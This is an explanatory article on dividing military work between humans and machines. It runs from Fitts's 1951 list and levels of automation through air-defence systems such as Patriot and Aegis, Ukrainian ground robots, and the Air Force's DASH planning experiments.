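# The division of labour between humans and machines in military command, leadership and political decision-making

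## What do command, control and the loop mean, and how is work divided between humans and machines?

The division of labour between humans and machines in military command concerns which tasks people in armed forces and governments should keep and which they should hand to machines. The tasks range from spotting an incoming missile to planning a campaign, leading soldiers and negotiating a peace treaty. Machines such as autopilots and guided missiles already do some of this work. Much of the current debate is about two newer kinds of machine. Decision-support systems give a human information or recommendations and leave the formal decision to that human. Autonomous weapons, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

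The usual proposal is to give machines the fast and dangerous work and keep command, leadership and diplomacy for people. Psychologists who study cockpits and control rooms have been proposing, criticising and revising such divisions since 1951, before the technology now in dispute existed. They call deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines "function allocation".

### Fitts's list

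In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. He and his nine co-authors wanted a general rule for dividing work between people and machines. They listed six respects in which humans surpassed the machines of the day, including the "ability to improvise and use flexible procedures" and the "ability to exercise judgment". They also listed five in which machines surpassed humans, including the "ability to perform repetitive, routine tasks". Taken literally, the list is a procedure for assigning each task to whichever does it better.

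Some of the human strengths on the list are out of date. Fitts's group also credited people with better long-term memory, with perceiving patterns of light and sound, and with reasoning inductively, from examples to a general rule. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list but concedes that machine learning had already brought induction to computers and that not all eleven statements still held. It defends the list as a description of what engineers do, which is to automate the tasks that machines do better than people and see little sense in automating the rest. That seems right, but it doesn't predict which tasks machines will do better ten years later. In 1951 Fitts's group compared people with "present-day machines" and added that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". The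 list is therefore not proof that judgement will always belong to people.

In 1962 Fitts himself raised a deeper difficulty with the list. He wrote that if psychologists understand how a person performs a task, they have a model of it, and somebody should be able to use that model to build a machine that does the task as well or better. Failure to build one shows only that psychologists don't yet understand the task. On this view, "judgement" may be more a label for whatever nobody has yet described than the name of an ability. De Winter and Dodou answer that the list explicitly allows for human abilities that resist mechanical description. Their example is induction, which no machine had achieved according to the 1951 report, but machine learning has since undermined that example.

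### Levels and functions of automation

Fitts's procedure hands each task whole to one party or the other. Real systems mostly share it out. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, which a person on the surface operates through a computer. The computer can run the arm by itself for short stretches, and the person watches, corrects and sometimes takes over. To describe such arrangements they drew up a scale of ten levels. It is best known in the simplified form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it:

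| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
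| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

The scale grades how a decision is made but mostly leaves out where the information came from. Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore split the work of any such system into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting) and let designers set a different level of automation for each.

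An air-defence crew guarding an airfield, for example, relies almost entirely on radar to acquire information, because nobody can see a missile sixty kilometres away. In the analysis stage, software joins the radar returns into tracks and labels each track friendly, hostile or unknown, based on its speed, height and heading and on whether it answers a coded identification signal. An operator may be able to change the label. Choosing means deciding whether to fire and, if so, at which tracks, in what order and with which interceptor. Acting means launching the interceptor and steering it to the target, and the steering is automatic.

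A missile that covers a kilometre a second leaves this crew one minute for all four functions. Suppose their commander moves only the choice of target from level five to level six. The interceptor, which used to launch only when somebody pressed a button, now launches unless somebody objects within, say, ten seconds. This moves one function by one level, but a crew that does nothing now allows the launch instead of preventing it. The levels can also overstate human control. A crew that approves every launch is at level five, but if its members never question the label "hostile", the analysis software has already done most of the choosing.

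### What automation does to the people who stay

Both schemes can mislead a designer into treating work as a fixed quantity, so that each task the machine takes on leaves the human with one fewer. Parasuraman and his co-authors themselves warned against this reading, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An operator who once plotted aircraft by hand and now supervises tracking software has new work to do, which includes knowing how the software tends to mislabel things and noticing when it has.

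The critics Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that machines cannot simply be substituted for people, that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, and that designers should stop asking who does what and ask how to make the machine a good "team player". De Winter and Dodou reply that this advice doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function, and that it is hard to prove wrong. They have a point, because someone designing an air-defence system has to decide whether an operator must press a button. But Dekker and Woods's argument is still useful as a warning about what happens after that decision.

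In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about chemical plants and flight decks, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to get rid of them. The designer automates what is easy to automate and leaves the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks are typically watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

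An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs skill, and skill fades without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, yet takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong and unusual actions are needed. The operator also needs a feel for what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Somebody who has to take over from an automatic system in a hurry starts without it. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of supervisors would lack the skills of the first, who had learned them by running the plant by hand before it was automated.

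Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. And if the designer installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. People also notice how such jobs affect them. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process back to manual.

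Much of this argument is based on a handful of industrial studies, and Bainbridge's paper reports no original experiment. The problem seems worse for an air-defence crew than for chemical plant operators, because the crew may watch an empty sky for weeks and then have only a minute to make an expert judgement. Fitts's report had raised the problem before Bainbridge did. It urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over from them, and predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their manual flying skill.

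Bainbridge still wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, and argued that a plant should not exist if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. In slower processes, if a person is to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace the person can follow, even when these are technically inferior. An army that wants a human check on every step therefore has to give up some of the machine's speed.

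### Command and control

Command and control are different, and the usual answer to how work is divided between humans and machines depends on the difference. Command is the authority and responsibility to set a force's purpose, make decisions for it and lead it. Control is the directing and monitoring that carries out those decisions. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), a statement of official doctrine, lists five elements of command, three that a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two that a commander does (making decisions and leading).

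These elements raise different questions about machines. People can test whether software makes sound decisions. Authority and accountability, however, depend on standing. A legislature or a superior confers the authority, and a court or an inquiry can later demand an explanation. A machine might pass every test of decision-making and still lack that standing.

Pigeau and McCann, two scientists at a Canadian defence laboratory, drew the line between command and control differently. In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), they defined command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". Control is the apparatus that commanders devise to make this possible and to manage risk, including standard procedures, rules of engagement, weapons and the chain of command. Command in this sense does not depend on rank. A private cut off from the unit who works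 out what to do next is commanding, while a platoon commander who passes on an order unchanged is only controlling. As evidence that no set of procedures suffices, Pigeau and McCann point to the work-to-rule, a protest in which employees do exactly what the regulations require and nothing more. This slows a business badly because it relies on its staff to solve the small problems that the regulations don't cover.

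Pigeau and McCann's definition of command is a good account of what armies want from people. It can't show that machines are unable to provide the same things, because it includes the word "human". Even an inventive plan made by a machine would not count as command. Pigeau and McCann openly call "only humans command" their fundamental assumption. They argue that only humans think flexibly enough to solve unexpected operational problems, accept responsibility for success and failure, and have the drive to improve a merely satisfactory performance. The claim about flexible thinking concerns what machines could do in 2002, and later evidence can overturn it.

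Pigeau and McCann's argument about responsibility is harder to refute, and it does not depend on the word "human" in their definition of command. They argue that a person's authority should match the responsibility that person accepts. They call authority without responsibility dangerous command, and responsibility without authority ineffectual command. Their example of ineffectual command is Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the United Nations force in Rwanda and felt fully responsible for a mission he lacked the power to carry out. On their account, empowering an automated system to fire produces both faults, because the system has authority but cannot accept responsibility, while the officer above it must still answer for the result with less control over it than before.

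### Mission command, intent and courses of action

Armies faced a version of this problem long before computers, since a general cannot supervise every lieutenant either. Many Western forces profess a solution called mission command, in which leaders state what they want to achieve and subordinates choose how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Prussian army of some 150 years ago and cites research showing that the forces that profess it practise it quite differently.

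Mission command rests on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge until dark, and the intent is to get the brigade and its vehicles across the river that night. If shellfire destroys the bridge at noon, the lieutenant can no longer carry out the order but, knowing the intent, can start looking for a ford.

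Better communications ought to help because everyone can share the same picture of the battle, but they also tempt senior officers to interfere. Pigeau and McCann cite the historian Martin van Creveld's account of Vietnam, where a company commander in a firefight might have the battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, the brigade commander above that, and the division commander higher still. The company commander had lost much of the freedom to decide, even though nothing had been automated.

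Before an operation, a commander's staff usually draws up several candidate plans, called courses of action. One might be to cross a river at the bridge at night, and another to cross at the ford at dawn. The staff compares the plans and the commander chooses one. On the ten-level scale, software that offers three courses of action is at level three, and software that recommends one is at level four. In both cases the commander makes the formal choice, but only among plans that other people or software devised.

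### The loops

In engineering, a loop is a cycle of feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and measures again. Military writers use the word for the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, a human on the loop can only interrupt, and a human out of the loop does neither. These positions correspond roughly to level five, level six, and level seven upwards. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a 2023 US Department of Defense directive, which defines it as a weapon that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". This definition applies whether or not a supervisor could still stop the weapon.

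All of this describes the narrow loop, the selection and engagement of a particular target. A wider loop surrounds it, made up of decisions about design, testing, rules of use, planning and political authority. People chose the data on which the air-defence software learned to recognise a missile, decided how many errors in testing were acceptable, and permitted automatic fire over this airfield but not over the civilian one nearby. Hepworth and colleagues emphasise this chain of human decisions when they argue that it is misleading to speak of a missing human, even with highly autonomous weapons. Their point holds only as far as the people in the chain understood what they were approving. The wider loop also means that a person can leave the narrow one and keep a good deal of influence, or press a button in the narrow one and have very little.

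Decisions in the wider loop fall at different levels of command. Tactical decisions concern particular battles and engagements, such as when the crew switches its system to automatic. At the operational level, commanders arrange battles into a campaign and decide, for example, which airfields to protect this month. Strategic decisions match military means to the aims of a war, as when a high command divides its scarce interceptors between the front and the cities. At the political level, governments decide whether to fight, for what, under which legal limits and on what terms to stop. A machine's success at one level is poor evidence that it is fit for another, since a tactical decision may allow one minute to respond to a known enemy missile, while a political decision may involve months of argument about what the country wants.

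Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must have enough understanding of a weapon's use of force, and enough influence over it. The phrase comes from the treaty talks on autonomous weapons, and Hepworth and colleagues would replace it with "meaningful human command".

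## Which military jobs have machines taken over, and why those?

Armed forces have mostly given jobs to machines because a person would be too slow or would be likely to die. If a job is too fast for people, the machine has to act without waiting for them. If a job is dangerous but not too fast for people, a person can do it remotely, using a screen and a radio link, and still make every decision. Most of the robots on the Ukrainian front are remote-controlled machines doing dangerous jobs, so they are weaker evidence about machine decision-making than one would expect from their numbers.

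### Speed

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. A ship's radar can first detect it at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres up can therefore detect a missile 5 metres above the waves at about 28 kilometres. At 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 40 seconds.

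The crew has only part of those 40 seconds to decide. A captain who wants time for a second attempt might aim to hit the missile 10 kilometres out. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second needs 10 seconds to get there, and the missile travels 7 kilometres in that time. The ship therefore has to launch when the missile is 17 kilometres away, about 16 seconds after it appeared. In those 16 seconds the crew or its software has to detect the missile, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft, decide and fire. If four missiles arrive together and one officer deals with them in turn, the officer has four seconds for each.

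The last defence is a gun with an effective range of about 1.5 kilometres, which the missile crosses in just over two seconds. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics estimates that even a person paying perfect attention takes about half a second to act on a problem after seeing it. That delay would use up about a quarter of the time available to fire, without allowing the gunner any time to think.

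In automatic mode, the Phalanx, a close-in gun on many American and allied warships, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without human help. Its search radar picks up a moving object, and its computer checks whether the object is approaching the ship at a speed within set limits. If so, a second radar tracks the object while the computer aims ahead of it and opens fire, at up to 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks the bullets as well as the target, and the computer keeps correcting the aim to close the gap between them. When the target breaks up or turns away, the gun stops firing and the search resumes. The Phalanx cannot distinguish friend from foe, so the crew has to decide when the sky is clear enough to switch it to automatic.

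Aegis, the combat system on larger American warships, works at longer range and distinguishes between targets more finely. Its crew writes rules in advance, such as one covering any object that flies towards the ship below 100 metres, faster than 500 metres a second, and doesn't answer an identification signal. In fully automatic mode, the ship fires at anything that fits a rule unless somebody stops it. Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, labels each radar track by comparing it with stored profiles of aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, it also chooses the targets and fires. People decide beforehand which profiles count as hostile, what the battery protects and when its launchers are ready. They make these decisions without time pressure, but about a class of objects they haven't yet seen.

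### Danger

In 1972 the British Army began sending a small tracked robot called Wheelbarrow to inspect and disarm car bombs in Northern Ireland. An operator steered it from behind cover, and the robot needed no intelligence of its own. Machines also took on mine clearance, and in Ukraine they now do it during assaults. According to Defence Blog's *Robots replace infantry in Ukraine’s Kharkiv offensive*, dozens of ground robots fired machine guns at Russian positions and laid and cleared mines in one attack in the Kharkiv sector.

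Robots do far more carrying than fighting. *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (UNITED24 Media) reports that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots between January and November 2026, with the monthly figure rising from 7,511 to 31,769. The robots take ammunition, food and water forward and bring wounded soldiers back, along roads where Russian drones attack moving vehicles and people. In November the National Guard showed a car-sized model that hauls 1.5 tons and can evacuate three casualties at once, according to *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026). Units log each mission in the army's battlefield software and specialists at a government technology agency verify it, so the mission counts are more reliable than most numbers from the war. By contrast, Ukraine's claim to have hit over 4,000 Russian ground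 robots in 2026 exceeds the General Staff's own tally of 3,213 since 2022, as Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*.

Assaults by ground robots are fewer and harder to verify. In the summer of 2025, one robot with a heavy machine gun held a road junction for 45 days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes how drones overhead spotted Russian movement and passed the position to the robot's remote operator. In an attack that same summer, robots carrying explosives drove at a trench and one blew itself up. The Deccan Herald reported that a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" then appeared, and two Russian soldiers walked out and were taken prisoner.

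In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without soldiers taking part, which bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first* (2026) calls a first. The Third Assault Brigade had already claimed the same feat, along with the first surrender to ground robots, in a statement carried by Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*. Soldiers have repeatedly surrendered to machines with nobody on board, although the first case is disputed. The Lowy Institute considers the surrender of three Russians near Lyman in January 2026 the likely first. It also cites the minister Mykhailo Fedorov's figure of more than 100 Russians who laid down their arms over the winter because of unmanned systems of all kinds.

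The fullest record for a single unit comes from NC13, a company of attack robots in Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Tucha (2026) interviewed its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. The unit reported carrying out more than 60 assault and special operations and 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines in nine months. It also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, which Zinkevych explains is the number of people whom robots replaced. For example, NC13 sends two exploding robots to destroy a dugout, a task that might take up to eight soldiers. Most of the people replaced would presumably have survived, so the number of deaths avoided must be much smaller.

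Robots also had a large part in Operation Vivaldi, the corps' counteroffensive around Lyman in 2026. In July a bomber drone carried a ground robot into action. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) describes this as apparently the first all-robot air assault. The corps claims 277 square kilometres and 16 villages, while Axe puts the liberated area at about 34 square miles (88 square kilometres). Part of the gap seems to depend on what counts as liberated. UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi, Phase Three* reports that only 50 of the 176 square kilometres the corps had brought under control by late September had been under Russian occupation.

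Infantry still did much of the work. *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (Terajima, 2026) describes soldiers crossing a minefield and then wading a river to reach Shandryholove, a village of 0.17 square kilometres that took more than a month to capture. The first group of three barely got across, and the next two set off mines and turned back. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) reports that robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers elsewhere in the operation, but soldiers had to ride in and hold the ground. In the autumn Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines near Lyman without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

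### Remote control and autonomy

People steered nearly all of these ground robots. Reuters reporters who visited NC13 saw operators in a command centre use game-style controllers to spray a tree line with a robot's machine gun (*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, The Jerusalem Post). A remote-controlled robot replaces the soldier in the field, but its operator still makes the decisions a soldier would.

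Software is starting to take over driving. One Ukrainian unit scans a route with a laser and builds a three-dimensional map, after which the robot covers almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that this frees the crew to watch for mines and Russian drones. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports a claim by the manufacturer Tencore that AI drove robots along a front-line route for 17 hours. In both cases the software follows a road, and people decide where the robot goes and why.

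Flying drones have been automated further, because jamming can cut a pilot's radio link just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot flies until the target appears on the screen and then marks it. Software on the drone compares each new camera image with the marked patch and steers towards it, so the drone can still reach the target if the link fails. Ukraine and Russia both use versions of this. Such a drone doesn't meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target, but nobody may be able to call it off in the last few seconds. Jamming gives armies a reason to automate even when a human pilot would be fast enough. For interceptor drones, speed is a reason too, because their targets are getting faster. UNITED24 Media reports that an AI-powered interceptor has brought down a Geran-5, a jet-powered Russian attack drone, for the first time.

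A few weapons select their own targets. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitting and then dives on it. The people who launch it choose the area and the type of signal, but they may not know which radar it will hit.

For combat aircraft, the public evidence comes mainly from tests. In 2023 the US Air Force let AI software fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard who could take over. In December 2025 an uncrewed Australian MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile while working with crewed aircraft. Air forces mostly intend to use such machines as "loyal wingmen". *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) describes how a human pilot would assign tasks to a handful of cheaper uncrewed aircraft, which would fly ahead to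 scout, jam, strike or draw fire. Software would fly these aircraft, while the pilot would act somewhat like a flight leader.

### What these tasks have in common

The tasks that machines now do without a person steering have a narrow goal. A close-in gun such as the Phalanx has to stop an object from reaching the ship, and a supply robot has to get to the end of a road. Feedback also comes quickly. The Phalanx measures its error many times a second, and a supply robot's crew knows within hours whether the ammunition arrived, so engineers can find and fix faults. The setting is also bounded, either naturally, like the open sea around a ship, or because people scanned the route first.

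The essay in Technology and Society draws a similar division, based on how uncertain the target is. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a mapped building from over 1,000 miles away more accurately than a pilot can, because the building doesn't move and planners have had days or weeks to study it. According to the essay, computer vision in 2019 could not handle moving, unexpected targets. That judgement may date quickly, but the division itself is more durable. When the machine does its part well, errors tend to come from the human part. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, and the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates.

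Clearing a building has none of these features. A squad has to recognise who is fighting, who is surrendering and who lives there, in unmapped rooms. According to the Reuters account, ground robots cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can, and they struggle with physical obstacles.

### Patriot in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system did the job it was designed for. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three airmen. Fox News reported that a third battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response.

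On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was not working. The crew had about a minute to act, believed the missile was heading for them, and fired. British investigators found that the stored profile for such missiles was far too broad for the threat Iraq posed. They also found that the army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The system was in automatic mode and fired when the crew made the launchers ready.

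The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have played a greater role in choosing targets. SpaceNews reported that the panel also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as calling the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and notes its puzzlement that nobody had properly fixed it.

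More human involvement would have helped in the F/A-18 shootdown, because nobody intended to fire at that moment. It is a less convincing remedy for the Tornado shootdown, where the crew decided to fire based on a false label. The crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes made the same kind of mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed more time or information from outside their own radar, but a battery facing a real missile can't safely wait.

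The sky over Iraq was also much less bounded than the settings that suited Patriot's automatic mode. The campaign involved about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine enemy missiles. If Patriot had misclassified only one sortie in ten thousand, it would still have labelled about four friendly aircraft as threats. An error rate that looks excellent on a test range can be unacceptable when nearly everything in the air is friendly.

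### Why people stay close to the robots

Ground robots have moved soldiers back from the most exposed positions, but often not very far. In *Inside Operation Vivaldi*, Delyurman (2026) describes time spent with a four-man drone crew who lived in a dugout less than 10 kilometres from contested ground. Two of them assembled each drone, carried it into a field and launched it, while the other two flew and navigated. Heavy shelling could delay their replacements. Crews stay close partly because a weak or distant signal is easier to jam, although satellite links let some operators work from further away.

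Weather and terrain cause more ordinary problems. Fog obscures cameras' view, strong wind grounds small drones and mud stops wheeled vehicles. A photograph in the UNITED24 Media report on the 203,000 missions shows soldiers near Kramatorsk helping a robot that had driven onto sand, although the robot was meant to keep soldiers out of sight on that road.

The robots also need replacing often. Near Kupiansk, a robot that used to last 12 to 15 missions now lasts three or four because of mines and attack drones, a robot commander told Mukhina (2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). If losses were that heavy everywhere, November's 31,769 missions would have used up between 8,000 and 11,000 robots. Losses near Kupiansk are probably worse than average, but even at the older lifespan, more than 2,000 robots would need replacing each month. People have to assemble,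 load and repair them, and NC13 does much of that work in a cramped workshop near the front.

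## Can a machine plan an operation, and what judgement is left to people?

Planning an operation has few of the features that make a ship's gun or a supply robot easy to automate, since the goal is often vague, the results may take weeks to arrive, and an enemy is trying to spoil them. But in a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, the best planning software produced workable plans about twice as often as military staff did. How much this result matters for command depends on how much of a commander's decision is in the plan.

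### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Goldfarb and the international relations scholar Lindsay argue that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use prediction in the statistical sense of filling in missing information, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgement means deciding which outcomes matter and how much.

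*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, gives the everyday example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but the decision depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying the umbrella.

A crew tracking an unidentified aircraft has the same kind of problem. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, H the harm done if the crew lets a hostile aircraft through, and F the harm done if it shoots down a friendly one. The expected harm is pH if the crew holds fire and (1 − p)F if it fires, so it should fire when p is greater than F / (F + H). This threshold depends on the ratio of F to H, which no radar can measure. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90% if shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad. An estimate of 80%, however accurate,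 would justify firing in the first case and holding fire in the second.

Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the things used with it, good data and clear judgement, to become more valuable, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. An army that can classify ten thousand vehicles a day needs somebody to decide what to do about each kind.

Easier prediction creates work for human judgement only as long as people can't write that judgement down in advance. If they can state it fully in the form "if X, then do Y", a machine can apply it to thousands of cases without further human input. The crew of an Aegis warship does this when it writes firing rules before a battle. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect such rules to concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation. Where cases vary too much for rules,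 somebody has to judge each one, and decisions spread down to junior personnel. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that people usually can't write their judgement down in advance in war, but the economics alone doesn't establish this.

### Sorting military tasks

Companies such as Amazon and FedEx have benefited from AI because they collect a lot of data and have decided what they want. War often lacks both conditions. Wars are rare, the enemy hides and lies, and people in the same government disagree about what they are fighting for. In a 2020 essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by these two conditions and name each combination. The table uses their names and adds some tasks they did not classify.

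| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Automation advantage: logistics, missile defence against familiar weapons | Automation risk: target identification, missile defence against unfamiliar weapons |
| Difficult judgement | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: choice of war aims |

Goldfarb and Lindsay give logistics as an example of a good candidate for automation. Peacetime bureaucracy has already standardised it, and everyone agrees on the goal of delivering ammunition. Its success still depends on the operational plan it supports. As they note in their National Interest article, efficient resupply could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined Ukrainian resistance.

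Missile defence belongs in two cells because its goal is clear but its data can be good or bad. A navy can test a ship's gun by firing practice missiles at it. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a project to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles, had no such test. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels and published his objections in 1985. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) revisits them. Parnas objected that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys when nobody could know the characteristics of either before the battle. He also pointed out that programmers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, which they would have no chance to do in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

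Target identification is riskier because a machine with a definite instruction and poor data will act on its mistakes. The judgement may also be less clear than it appears in the table. Lawyers find it hard to classify a villager who drives ammunition to the front one day a week, and better camera images wouldn't resolve the question.

Choosing war aims is the clearest example of a judgement left to people. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, calls deciding "what is worth killing and dying for" the pinnacle of judgement in national security. A government may want more influence, lower costs and less risk of war, but it cannot fully achieve all three. Intelligence can show what the government would have to give up for each, but not which the country should want most.

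Lindsay's 2023 article uses a 2017 checklist by an economist and a computer scientist to explain why so much of war falls outside the top left cell. The checklist lists eight conditions that favour machine learning, but some of it is now out of date. According to the checklist, machine learning suits tasks that don't require long chains of reasoning or an explanation of the decision. Current language models reason through long problems and will write an explanation on request, although the explanation may not match how the model reached its answer.

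Other conditions on the list concern the task, so better models don't remove the difficulty. Machine learning works best when there are many examples, when feedback is clear, and when the thing to be learned doesn't change quickly. Lindsay points out that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will make war harder for AI to learn. Once a machine has become good at solving one problem, an intelligent opponent also has a reason to set a different one. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, partly because opponents can adapt in this way.

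### The DASH experiments

Planning is in the "human-machine teaming" cell, where the data are plentiful but people have to guide and check the machine. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to test how much of this work machines could do.

In the second experiment, DASH-2, machines produced 10 courses of action in about 8 seconds, while human staff produced 3 in about 16 minutes, so the machines were about 400 times faster per plan. However, some of the machines' plans would not have worked, so somebody had to check them. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three.

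At DASH-3, in Las Vegas that September, AI tools from six companies competed with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged. Others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the Air Force rated 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The human plans took about 19 minutes, and the machines were up to 90% faster. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up.

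The comparison is uneven. The 97% is for the best of six tools, whereas the 48% covers the human participants generally. The organisers also chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour to solve them in deliberately stressful conditions. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Staff officers normally work on classified networks with real performance data, but getting new software approved for them can take months, so the Air Force used unclassified approximations of the data.

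Some of these handicaps also applied to the machines. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the data were new to both. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that the people often became overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas "the computer does not forget". Machines seem likely to keep that advantage. A staff would probably do much better than 48% with a week to plan and its own data, but it would have neither just after a surprise attack.

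The company with the best tool had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing into a form its algorithm could use. The briefing contained the commander's intent and the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. People had therefore supplied clear judgement and good data before the software started. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, they had moved the task from "human-machine teaming" to "automation advantage".

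DASH-3 therefore fits the theory quite well, but it is less reassuring for human planners than the theory seems to be. If a company can move a planning task from one cell to another by preparing the data, an army can do the same with many other tasks. Much of the preparation was reformatting, which current language models can do themselves.

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps the Air Force programme lists between a problem and an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent and uncorrected, it would complete all 13 without a mistake only about 67% of the time. Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for planning staffs to use, although American forces have used a different system, Maven, to help choose targets in the Iran war.

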